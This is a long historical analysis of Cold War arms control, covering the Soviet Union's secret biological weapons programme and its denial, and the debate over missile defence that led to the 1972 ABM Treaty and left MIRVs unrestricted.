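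Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor, had run the biological programme for the General Staff since the 1950s. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in Biopreparat, said that by the late 1960s it had become so unproductive that the military command considered closing it. Some defence ministry officials complained that it was not "solving problems", and thought that the growing Soviet nuclear arsenal made biological weapons unnecessary. Ovchinnikov's proposal gave Smirnov an answer to these officials, because their objections to the old weapons did not necessarily apply to new ones.

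Some Soviet officials, then, held roughly the American view, and for much the same reason. They lost the argument, and the way each government made its decision may help explain why. Nixon's review had brought in several agencies, and the president's science adviser questioned the weapon's military value in front of the Joint Chiefs. In Moscow, one of the leadership's two scientific advisers was the weapon's main promoter. Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them largely to the defence ministry. The programme was so secret that few people, even in the General Staff, knew of it, and most of the bodies that normally helped choose weapons were not involved. Zilinskas also suggests, though no document confirms it, that Brezhnev may have welcomed a large new military programme as a way to reassure colleagues who disliked his easing of relations with the West.

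### Whether Moscow believed Nixon

Smirnov could also argue that the Americans were cheating. Former scientists from the programme told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the tour was superficial.

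Neither fact is good evidence of what the leadership believed when it decided. Petrovsky's visit came afterwards, and the briefings record only what the state told its scientists, who needed a reason to do the work. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the American programme had ended but may not have passed this on. Military intelligence habitually exaggerated American capabilities, which helped the armed forces get money. Some misunderstandings were probably sincere. In 1970 a journal of the US Army's staff college published an article about weapons that would exploit genetic differences between populations. A Soviet officer would naturally have taken it for official policy, as it would have been in a Soviet journal.

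From 1965 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive biological programme. Leitenberg reports that the National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and that the false messages stopped by the middle of that year.

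Historians disagree about whether this mattered. Garthoff (2000) thinks it may have. He named *Polyakov's Run* after Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked for the Americans, and asks in the subtitle whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". The timing fits, since the messages reached Moscow while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case. An officer who doubted the need for a bigger programme would have found it hard to dispute a secret report that the Americans had one.

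Leitenberg calls the operation incomprehensibly foolish but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision. The Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, and Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme. Leitenberg also interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists, and reached the same conclusion.

The later papers don't mention the deception, but this is weak evidence that it had no effect, because officials writing in 1986 had no particular need to cite an agent's report from 1970. The case that it did have an effect is also incomplete, because Moscow was already alarmed and responding more than two years before the false messages about Nixon's decision. Garthoff found an index entry for a top-secret Soviet decree of August 1967, which reviewed evidence of a large American programme and ordered corresponding preparations.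 According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the joint history takes a position between the two, calling the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. The evidence seems to support no more than that. The false reports may have helped Smirnov in an argument, but the programme had enough other reasons behind it that it could have gone ahead without them.

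### Refusing to come second

A belief that the other side was cheating could matter even to officers who thought little of the weapon. Chemical weapons are the better-documented example. Colonel-General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, told American interviewers after the Cold War that chemical weapons had "lost their significance" once nuclear weapons arrived. He described them as a secondary means of fighting that the Soviet Union would have used only in retaliation. Even so, he said, Moscow was unwilling to let the Americans get ahead in chemical weapons, so it built an equivalent of everything they had.

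Low value alone does not produce restraint. In the model, *v* and *b* were both small, but Soviet leaders still believed they would suffer a substantial loss *d* if the Americans had the weapon and they did not. That is an assurance game, and neither side trusted the other to abstain. Harold Brown, the US secretary of defense from 1977, expected the Soviet Union to use chemical weapons in a war even if NATO did not. General Wheeler had argued for American chemical weapons on much the same grounds as Danilevich gave. Each superpower kept a large stock of a weapon it regarded as secondary, largely because the other had one.

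Danilevich's claim about retaliation deserves caution, because a retired general has some reason to describe old arsenals as defensive. His admission that the weapons had little importance is easier to believe. But he was not talking about biological weapons, which do not come up in the two volumes that resulted from the interviews.

His rule explains the Soviet leaders' 1971 decision only if they thought Nixon was lying about ending the American biological programme. The Americans really had given it up, so a leadership that only wanted to keep level had nothing left to match. If the leaders knew this, they were trying to get ahead. Without the documents it is impossible to say what they believed, and different people in the small group that knew of the decision may have had different motives.

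### Exposure and denial

The West suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme long before anyone from inside it described it. In 1979 anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological site, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The British and American governments got their first detailed inside account when Pasechnik defected to Britain in late October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal papers to show that the Soviet foreign ministry proposed a modest exchange of information with the United States in January 1990. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that this would contradict all earlier Soviet statements that the country had never had such weapons, and the foreign ministry backed down within a day.

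On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a letter with a very selective history of the biological weapons programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to one another as well as to the world. Gorbachev knew by then that the programme was illegal, yet he repeatedly denied its existence to President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and the American secretary of state, James Baker. In August his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Baker, "We have no biological weapons."

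Gorbachev gave up far more important weapons in these years, so it is odd that he protected this programme. The Politburo had been discussing destroying the stocks since 1986, but planned to keep the rest of the programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British officials pressed the Soviet leadership to close it. His explanation is that Gorbachev was politically weak. Gorbachev was losing Eastern Europe, faced food shortages and demands for independence at home, and had come to rely on hardliners. By this stage the programme's fate depended less on judgments of its military worth than on who would have to admit to it.

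Western experts made their first visits in January 1991 and left more suspicious. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme in violation of the BWC, and ordered it to stop. But he kept the military officials who had run it and had advised him to continue it. After further defections, the United States and Britain pressed Russia to agree to the Trilateral Statement of September 1992, which promised them access to the defence ministry's biological sites.

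The promise came to little. Russian negotiators wanted definitions and procedures settled before any visit to the military sites, and asked for access to American military laboratories abroad in return. The talks ended in 1996. Western aid for converting the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work brought access to those sites and assurance that their work had become legitimate, but the three main military institutes stayed closed. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and took the official position that the Soviet Union had only ever done defensive research.

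The BWC still has no inspectors. DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, told the Senate that the department hoped to have an AI system for verifying the convention "in the very near term". Meanwhile, outsiders have to interpret evidence such as satellite images, which show heavy construction at the closed military site in Sergiev Posad, near Moscow. *Risky Business*, from the American research group NTI, quotes the site's commander calling it the backbone of Russia's defence against biological attack. The BWC permits such a defence, but Russia has told the other parties that it has "nothing new to declare" about its defensive research.

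The U.S. State Department (2025), however, states without qualification in its compliance report for 2024 that Russia maintains an offensive biological warfare programme, in violation of Articles I and II of the convention. It had published the same finding in 2021. As evidence, it cites the renovation of the same site, Russia's incomplete declarations, and Russia's failure to show that it ever dismantled what it inherited. The public report contains no direct proof of current weapons work, and it says only that the modernised buildings "could support" an offensive programme.

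## Why nationwide missile defence came to seem pointless

American officials gave up biological weapons because they saw little use for them, but a working shield against nuclear missiles would have saved tens of millions of lives. Both superpowers spent heavily trying to build one. American officials turned against the idea in the 1960s because they expected the Soviet Union to cancel the gain by adding missiles.

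Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara set out the reasoning late in 1966, when the pressure to build a missile defence was strong. He wrote in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that the Soviet Union had begun to deploy anti-ballistic missiles around Moscow, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American system, and Congress had voted money to prepare for production for the first time since 1959.

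### How the interceptors were supposed to work

The army began its first system, Nike-Zeus, in 1955. The interceptor was slow, so its crew would have had to fire while the target was still in space. The radars turned mechanically and could follow only a few objects at once. The army planned to fire three interceptors at each incoming missile. In 1959 it proposed a deployment costing $13 to $14 billion, but President Eisenhower insisted on more testing first. McNamara later thought that most of the system would have needed replacing almost before it was ready.

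Its successor, Nike-X, had radars that steered their beams electronically and could follow far more objects. A long-range radar would detect the attack and compute its path. A missile called Spartan, with a range of more than 700 kilometres, would destroy the warheads high above the atmosphere with X-rays from a nuclear explosion. Sprint, a smaller missile that could climb 24 kilometres in ten seconds, would target any that got past. About a dozen Spartan batteries could give the whole country some cover. Sprint could reach only about 40 kilometres, so the planners reserved it for the largest cities.

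Decoys were the most obvious way to defeat such a system. In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and a radar may not be able to tell them apart. Crews firing Sprint interceptors could wait until the atmosphere slowed the lighter decoys, but this protected only cities that had Sprints. An attacker could aim at other cities, or explode warheads on the ground outside the defended areas and let the wind carry the fallout in.

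Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere also create regions that radar cannot penetrate. The attacker could cause such a blackout deliberately with its first warheads, and the defender's own interceptors might cause another. The effect is worst at great heights and low radar frequencies, so it mainly threatened the long-range radar. Raising the frequency reduced the problem but made the radar more expensive. McNamara admitted that nobody knew how many explosions it would take to blind the system.

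Finally, the attacker could send more warheads. By the mid-1960s American engineers were developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which put several warheads on one missile and aim each at its own target. In an analysis for the secretary of state, Kitchen (1966) expected the number of warheads on American missiles to rise from about 1,400 to more than 4,000 by 1972 without any increase in launchers.

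### What it cost to stop a warhead

Suppose the Soviet Union fires 1,000 warheads and the United States has 2,000 interceptors, each with an illustrative 70 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fires two interceptors at each warhead and their failures are independent, each warhead has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of surviving both, so about 90 get through. If the radars cannot tell decoys from warheads, the same interceptors have to cover more targets.

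| Attack | Interceptors for each object | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 warheads | Two | 90 |
| 1,000 warheads and 1,000 decoys | One | 300 |
| 1,000 warheads and 3,000 decoys | One for every second object | 650 |

A defence of cities has to be almost perfect to be worth much. McNamara said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) that 400 American weapons of about one megaton each would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. A Soviet defence would have had to stop over four-fifths of them to let fewer than 400 through.

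The Pentagon's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost-exchange ratio. McNamara compared a light defence of 25 cities (Posture A) with a heavier defence of 50 (Posture B). Moving from A to B meant adding 6,200 Sprint interceptors and their radars, which would have cost $9.5 billion to build and $3.4 billion to run for ten years, or about $2.1 million for each extra interceptor.

Decoys were much cheaper. In an earlier memorandum on strategic forces, McNamara budgeted $214 million for decoys and similar devices for 1,000 Minuteman missiles, or about $0.2 million a missile. If Soviet decoys cost the same, and each set placed just one convincing decoy beside a warhead, the defender would need two more interceptors. It would spend $4.2 million to counter $0.2 million worth of decoys, a ratio of about 20. The United States had also spent $1.2 billion on developing such devices, and adding that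 to the attacker's costs lowers the ratio to about 3. But this is a little unfair to the attacker, because the defender's costs leave out the $4 billion the United States was investing in missile defence research.

With real warheads, the cost comparison depended on how many each missile carried. If the attacker in the example adds another 1,000 warheads, the defender must fire three interceptors at most of the warheads to keep the number getting through at 90. This requires about 3,400 more interceptors, at a cost of $7.1 million per added warhead. McNamara put the ten-year cost of 650 large mobile Soviet missiles at about $20 billion, or $31 million each. If each missile carries one warhead, the ratio of the defender's added cost to the attacker's is only 0.23, and the defender can easily keep up. If each carries six, a warhead costs the attacker $5.1 million and the ratio rises to 1.4.

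Official estimates had also become more favourable to defence, and by these estimates cost alone did not make it pointless. Kitchen reported that earlier studies put the cost of an American ABM system at 2 to 10 times what the Soviet Union would pay to overcome it, while the new estimate put the two costs about equal. McNamara's estimate of the ratio depended on how many Americans Soviet planners thought they had to be able to kill. If the number was 22 million, the United States would have to spend $4 for every Soviet dollar. At 44 million, each side would spend the same, and at 66 million, the Soviet Union would spend $1.67 for every American dollar.

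### McNamara's argument

What did make it pointless, in McNamara's view, was that Soviet leaders would pay whatever was necessary. His argument had five steps:

1. The United States deters attack by being able to destroy the Soviet Union even after a Soviet first strike.
2. Soviet leaders want the same ability against the United States.
3. An effective American defence would take that ability away from them.
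4. They have the technology and the money to restore it with more missiles.
5. They would therefore restore it, and both countries would spend a great deal without becoming safer.

McNamara estimated that without a new defence, a Soviet first strike in 1976 might kill 100 million Americans. If the Soviet Union did not respond, Posture A, a defence costing about $10 billion, would reduce deaths to 15 million, and Posture B, costing about $20 billion, would reduce them to 10 million. But if the Soviet Union added 200 mobile missiles in response to Posture A, deaths would rise to 90 million. If it added 650 in response to Posture B, they would rise to 75 million. The estimates counted only deaths from blast and fallout, and assumed that the interceptors worked well.

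Even with a full Soviet response, Posture B saved 25 million people, but McNamara did not regard this as a meaningful reduction in deaths. General Wheeler of the Joint Chiefs argued that a full system might save 50 to 80 million lives, according to Time's *The ABM*, and the Chiefs thought some protection was better than none. McNamara replied that the competition would not stop after one Soviet response. The State Department's *Draft Notes of Meeting* record him predicting "two decades of escalatory action". He expected that a defence against the Soviet Union, once begun, would cost about $40 billion over ten years.

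The second step was the least certain, because McNamara was inferring Soviet aims from Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union was putting new missiles in protected silos, which made sense if it feared an American first strike. The best evidence that a superpower would respond to a defence came from the United States, which was already developing MIRVs and decoys in case the Soviet Union built a large ABM system. But the Soviet Union had for years spent more than the United States on defence against bombers, although American officials believed that about 85 per cent of their bombers would still get through. Soviet leaders might therefore not have shared McNamara's view of when a defence was pointless.

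McNamara also told Johnson that the Soviet deployment was a mistake the United States had no reason to copy. He thought the right response to Soviet interceptors was more American warheads, so the United States should do without a nationwide defence whatever the Soviet Union did. He still wanted an agreement, because the United States had to spend money to overcome Soviet interceptors.

### Kosygin's reply

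Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had heard a version of this argument before he met Johnson. Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, and George Brown, the foreign secretary, raised ABMs with him in London in February 1967. American notes on the British record, now in the National Security Archive (1967), show that Kosygin accepted much of McNamara's reasoning. He said he fully understood how one side's defences led the other to build up its offensive weapons, and that any child knew offensive weapons were easier to buy. He also said he did not want to develop ABMs, because they were very costly.

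Kosygin objected to the conclusion. He asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". He argued that if the two sides gave up ABMs, they would spend the savings on offensive weapons, and that if every country could perfect its defences, nuclear war would become impossible. He wanted a programme for giving up all nuclear weapons.

Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June. Johnson had McNamara present the case over lunch on the first day. According to Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, a summary of the talks, McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons, and Kosygin answered that he would discuss the arms race only as a whole. Kosygin had already told Johnson that ABMs were not the root of world tension and that the excessive growth of offensive weapons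 was much more to blame. He also complained that an earlier speech by McNamara took a "commercial approach".

At lunch on 25 June, Johnson twice asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin said the American proposals still seemed to cover only defensive systems, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Johnson denied this. Kosygin then said he saw little prospect of disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

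McNamara later recalled that Kosygin turned red, pounded the table and called defence moral and offence immoral. In the much milder summary, probably written early in 1968, Kosygin "did not quite agree", though a diplomatic summary may well leave out a raised voice. But the London record makes it hard to believe that Kosygin simply failed to understand that defence could fuel an arms race.

Kosygin had reasons to be wary of the American offer. In 1966 the United States had 934 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union between 310 and 364. The United States also had 512 missiles on submarines, about four times the Soviet number. An early freeze on both offence and defence would have preserved that lead. In a letter sent to Secretary of State Dean Rusk from Moscow that August, also in the National Security Archive (1967), the sender described assuring the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin,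 that the Americans were "not trying to freeze an advantage". Kosygin was also right that a ban on defences would not by itself remove any missiles.

### The scientists disagree

In January 1967 Johnson called in the government's leading scientists. The White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967) lists his science adviser, Donald Hornig, and three previous presidential advisers among those present. Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research who also attended, later wrote that when asked about defending the population against a Soviet attack, the scientists answered no without dissent.

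But a few months earlier, a Defense Science Board (1966) task force under the physicist Richard Latter had told the Pentagon that ABMs deserved more money. American missiles were already due to get decoys. If the budget could not cover both a defence and further major improvements to the missiles, the task force thought that money spent on defence "might buy substantially more deterrence". It judged ABMs by how much they added to deterrence, whereas McNamara's figures mostly measured how many lives they could save.

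In San Francisco on 18 September 1967, McNamara said that the Soviet Union would be strongly motivated to cancel out any heavy American missile defence system. He then announced that the United States would build a light one against China (University of Toronto, *U.S. Department of Defense Press Release*, 1967). Halperin later called this speech the most puzzling event in the story. The two parts of the speech conflict less than they seem to, because the argument against a nationwide defence assumed a rival who could afford to respond. McNamara estimated that a light system would cut American deaths from 5 million to none in an attack by 25 Chinese missiles, and from 10 million to 1 million in an attack by 75. He thought modest additions could keep the damage low well beyond 1985.

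Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, two physicists who had worked on nuclear weapons, disputed this in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They argued that any country able to build a long-range missile could also equip it with cheap devices to defeat the defence. It could scatter short wires that filled the radar screen with echoes, release balloons that looked like warheads, or set off an explosion to black out the radars. The attacker could decide late which of these methods to use, while the defender had to prepare for all of them years ahead. Garwin and Bethe also warned that the Soviet Union might respond to a light system as if it were the start of a heavy one.

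Their article explained to the public the physics behind a debate that had mostly been secret. It was most persuasive about Spartan, which had to pick out warheads in space. Sprint was less vulnerable to light decoys, and Bethe accepted one use for it, protecting Minuteman silos, in 1969 testimony to a Senate subcommittee reported in Time's *The ABM*.

Defending missile silos is easier than defending cities, because a country can lose most of its missiles and still retaliate. McNamara calculated that under a worst-case Soviet threat in 1974, a light defence would raise the number of surviving Minuteman missiles from 90 to 280. But the benefit depended heavily on the design. In 1971 National Security Council staff estimated that a later four-site system would save only about 10 more missiles than no defence, against the worst threat they foresaw for 1979.

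Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, rejected the whole approach. He argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1969 that a government should prefer saving its own people to being able to kill the enemy's, which is close to what Kosygin had said in London. Brennan's argument is strongest when the cost-exchange ratio is near 1, as the Pentagon's 1966 estimates suggested it was. It becomes much weaker once the attacker has MIRVs and good decoys, because the defender then pays more to save fewer people.

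### How the Soviet position changed

Less than three years after Glassboro, Soviet negotiators accepted the principle of limiting each side to a defence of its capital. As with biological weapons, historians have far better records of the American side. Most of the documents are American reports of what Soviet officials said and built.

According to the letter from Moscow in August 1967, Dobrynin indicated that the Soviet government had already debated the matter at length. He complained that opponents of an agreement, whom the letter's writer took to be the military, could produce technical arguments that no diplomat could answer.

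The Moscow system was also in difficulty. In 1966 McNamara reported six complexes under construction, with 16 launchers each, and a seventh on which work had stopped. They used mechanically steered radars of a kind the United States had abandoned, and cost at least $15 million for each missile on a launcher. In an August 1970 memorandum cited in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), CIA analysts found that the Soviet Union had significantly reduced its plans for the system. They thought Soviet planners had probably realized that an attacker could overwhelm it or exhaust its interceptors.

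Meanwhile, in 1969, President Nixon proposed Safeguard, a new 12-site system against accidental launches and a small Chinese attack. Some of the sites were placed to defend missile silos. When arms talks opened in Helsinki that November, the Soviet delegation expressed concern about Safeguard, and the delegation's head, Vladimir Semenov, worried that ABM systems were destabilizing. Kissinger told Nixon that Moscow most likely wanted a limited system against attacks by other countries. Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on."

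The Soviet Union was willing to give up nationwide missile defence. In April 1970 the Americans proposed, among other options, that each side defend only its capital. The Soviet delegation showed interest at once and strongly reaffirmed its acceptance in August. In March 1971 the Americans asked for four sites to defend their missiles, while the Soviet Union would have one site around Moscow. Soviet negotiators thought the idea absurd. The Soviet side also proposed an explicit ban on nationwide defence.

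These documents show that Soviet policy changed, but not why. The explanation that Moscow had lost faith in its own system rests on a guess by the CIA. The evidence that Moscow feared an expensive race is mainly Kosygin's remarks about cost in 1967, and Semenov's worries about stability may have been partly a negotiating position. Fear of Safeguard is also hard to reconcile with a belief that defence was useless, since a government sure it could overcome an American system cheaply had little reason to worry about one. Perhaps Soviet leaders thought defence was pointless for them but might work for the Americans, who had better radars and more money. That would fit the view that each side signed for its own gain.

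Participants' memories fill some of the gaps, but they need checking. Burr found that Kissinger left the four-to-one offer of March 1971 out of his memoirs and wrongly accused the American delegation of delaying it. Some American scientists later recalled persuading Soviet colleagues at private conferences, a claim that has become important to theories about the influence of expert communities. The American negotiating records cannot show whether those conversations reached the Soviet leadership.

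### What the treaty limited and how satellites could check it

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972, and it remained in force until the United States withdrew in 2002. It allowed each country two sites of 100 interceptors, one to protect its capital and the other a field of intercontinental missiles. A protocol signed in July 1974 reduced this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept the one near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

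A hundred interceptors could do little against thousands of warheads, but the treaty also tried to stop either side from preparing a larger system. The Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance* explains that the treaty banned launchers that could reload rapidly and ABMs based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, which made them less useful for guiding interceptors over the interior. The treaty still allowed defences against shorter-range missiles.

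Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and other equipment, and promised not to interfere with the other's. Such monitoring was possible because a nationwide defence needed large radars and many fixed launch sites, which are hard to hide. The United States had counted the radars and launchers around Moscow while they were still under construction, whereas it could not detect biological weapons production without inspectors. A nationwide defence also took years to build, so either side would have had time to add warheads if it saw the other start. McNamara had expected that a system approved in January 1967 would not be complete until 1974 or 1975.

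Satellite images did not always show what a site was for. In 1966 American intelligence had identified at least 22 missile complexes in another Soviet system, called Tallinn, but could not agree whether they were meant to shoot down aircraft, missiles or both. To deal with this problem, the treaty banned converting anti-aircraft weapons to ABM use and testing them against long-range missiles. It did not restrict laboratory research, because neither country could observe what the other did indoors. A joint commission handled doubts about compliance.

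The United States activated its Grand Forks site in October 1975 and shut it down within months, because it cost too much to run for the little protection it gave. The Soviet Union kept its defence around Moscow.

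## Whether the ABM Treaty rested on a shared belief

Historians working from declassified American papers have found that some of the officials who shaped the ABM Treaty thought missile defence could give the United States an advantage, and wanted a treaty anyway. This is at odds with the usual account, in which the United States and the Soviet Union signed because both had come to accept McNamara's argument. The Arms Control Association, for example, explains that the two sides expected limits on defence to reduce the need for more offensive weapons. On that account, the treaty would be a good example of mutual belief.

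### A treaty for opposite reasons

Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that American officials supported limits on ABMs for incompatible reasons. Gerard Smith, who ran the government's arms control agency and led its negotiators, thought missile defences were inherently destabilizing, as did William Rogers, the secretary of state. Laird and Packard, at the Pentagon, expected American strengths in precision manufacturing, electronics and computing to produce a far better defence than the Soviet Union could build. Many of their colleagues saw the Safeguard system as a first step towards such a defence.

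Congress made Laird and Packard change their tactics. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase of Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie. The two men concluded that they would not get all 12 sites any time soon, and began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had allowed the United States.

Maurer's best evidence is that the Pentagon asked for more when Congress seemed willing to pay for more. In the summer of 1970, senators hinted that they might fund more sites to defend missile fields, and the Pentagon later demanded four American sites for one Soviet site. It then proposed placing several short-range interceptors beside each missile silo, thousands in all, while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow site. Nixon and Kissinger refused because they thought the Soviets would never agree. These plans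 show that the Pentagon wanted an unequal treaty. They don't prove that it still believed in defending cities, because they were for defending silos, which even Bethe had accepted.

In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve equality at worst and "a U.S. edge at best". But in the same month, according to Burr, he advised that a complete ban on ABMs was probably not in the American interest, because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike.

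That advice exposes a gap in the case against defence, which was mostly about a full-scale attack. Suppose the United States has 200 interceptors, each with a 70 per cent chance of a hit. Against 1,000 warheads, they stop about 140 and let 860 through. But if an American first strike has already destroyed 900 of those warheads, the defenders can fire two interceptors at each of the remaining 100, and only about 9 get through. Kissinger could accept McNamara's arithmetic and still see value in a defence, but only as part of a plan in which the United States attacked first.

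Maurer also notes that the treaty let each side keep testing and research new kinds of defence. Either side could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, under a clause that the Pentagon and Kissinger's staff insisted on over Soviet objections. Maurer concludes that Laird and his allies saw the treaty as a way to hold off Soviet deployments until American technology and politics were ready.

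The withdrawal clause is weak evidence for this. The 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests has a very similar one, and so does the Biological Weapons Convention, which covered a weapon the United States did not want. Burr's documents also complicate the picture of Packard. In August 1971 the Joint Chiefs opposed restrictions on future technologies such as lasers, and Packard supported them. Nixon then sought the treaty's ban on ABMs anywhere but at fixed sites on land, but he protected research on fixed land-based lasers and told his negotiators not to discuss it in detail, so that Moscow would not notice the American interest.

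### What Nixon said in private

James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2018) addresses the same question, drawing on declassified conversations that Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon had with their most trusted advisers (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). According to LSE's summary of the book, Cameron claims that all three hid their true beliefs behind "a façade of strategic language". On this account, Nixon still thought nuclear superiority mattered but had to defend equality in public.

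Some of Nixon's recorded remarks fit this well. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) quotes him telling Kissinger on 6 May 1972, twenty days before the signing, that he "couldn't care less" about the arms talks. The previous August, Nixon had assured Laird and the Joint Chiefs that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves".

Private remarks are not always sincere, however. Nixon had good reason to sound tough in front of the Joint Chiefs, whose support he needed. In early May 1972 he was about to mine North Vietnam's harbours and thought Moscow might cancel the summit, so he may have been preparing himself to lose the agreement.

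Nixon's beliefs may not have decided American policy. Burr attributes the weak support for ABMs in Congress to fear of an arms race, distrust of the military and its suppliers, and doubts about whether the system would work. These were largely the scientists' arguments. The belief that defence was pointless influenced American policy partly through senators who held it and could refuse to fund ABMs.

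### Why the negotiators left MIRVs alone

In May 1972, Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a five-year interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 land-based intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile carried. The United States was already deploying multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs), and the Soviet Union had none in service.

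American officials continued the MIRV program even though they had first justified it as a way to overwhelm Soviet interceptors, which the treaty now limited to 200. This suggests they did not think nuclear advantage in general was meaningless. Kissinger told senators that June that the American lead in warheads would last for the period of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too. His deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that American missiles would carry about 5,900 warheads and Soviet ones 3,700.

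Gerard Smith had foreseen this in 1969, when he warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". MIRVs were also particularly dangerous to leave out. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker aims two warheads at each silo in case one fails. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one and ends up worse off. If each carries ten, 200 missiles are enough to attack all 1,000 silos. Each side then has a reason to fire first in a crisis.

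The Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs in 1974, and its missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads. As in the example, a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could have destroyed the best American land-based missiles in a surprise attack, according to the OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970. A decade later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist*, he was joining calls to remove MIRVs.

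Kieninger calls this the "MIRV mistake". The unilateral advantage was real but lasted only about four years, and Kissinger had not planned for what would follow. But several senior officials in the mid-1970s thought the threat to the silos was not serious, since the United States could also retaliate from submarines and bombers.

Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) goes further and argues that this kind of competition was rational. Its central claim is that each side's ability to retaliate was more fragile than most scholars assumed, so a state could gain by making its rival less sure that it could retaliate. The threat could divert the rival's money, reassure allies and make the rival more cautious, even if neither side ever escaped the stalemate. The United States was better at technology and the Soviet Union at producing large numbers of weapons, so an agreement that capped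 numbers but not quality suited Washington. Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues debated the book with Green in *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021).

Green went through about 20,000 pages of archival documents. In one of them, from 1976, the State Department estimated that with a planned new missile, an American first strike in the mid-1980s would destroy nearly 90 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads. On that estimate, hundreds of warheads would still have survived.

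Charles Glaser, a political scientist whose earlier work Green criticizes, replied that the officials in the documents wanted more accurate missiles but seldom said that these could undermine Soviet retaliation, and rarely considered how Moscow might respond. Green answered that if anyone had openly endorsed undermining Soviet retaliation, the aim would have leaked and Congress would have killed it. This may be true, but it makes Green's claim hard to test.

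Green and Glaser also disagree about why there was no MIRV ban. Glaser thinks the armed forces could effectively veto one, because the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty that the Joint Chiefs opposed. Green finds in the records that a ban would have required the United States to suspend testing first, and that Nixon's advisers feared Congress would never let testing resume, even if the Soviet Union cheated or dragged out the talks while it caught up. Even Smith agreed that a suspension would be hard to end. Green's evidence is stronger here because it comes from the discussions themselves, while Glaser's comes mostly from later memoirs and second-hand reports.

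Each side's offers suggest that neither was trying very hard to ban MIRVs. In 1970 the United States, which had already tested them, proposed to ban testing and deployment, with inspectors on the ground. This would have preserved its lead in knowledge. The Soviet Union, which had not yet tested any, proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, which would have let it catch up.

None of this proves that the same officials saw an advantage in nationwide defence, which MIRVs made even less promising. A government could consistently believe that more warheads were worth having but more interceptors were not.

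### Reagan's programme and Nitze's test

On 23 March 1983 Reagan, by then president, called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) studied lasers and interceptors in space that would destroy missiles in the first few minutes of flight. One early hit on a missile carrying ten warheads would destroy all ten. So MIRVs, which had made defence near the target harder, made it more attractive to attack missiles just after launch.

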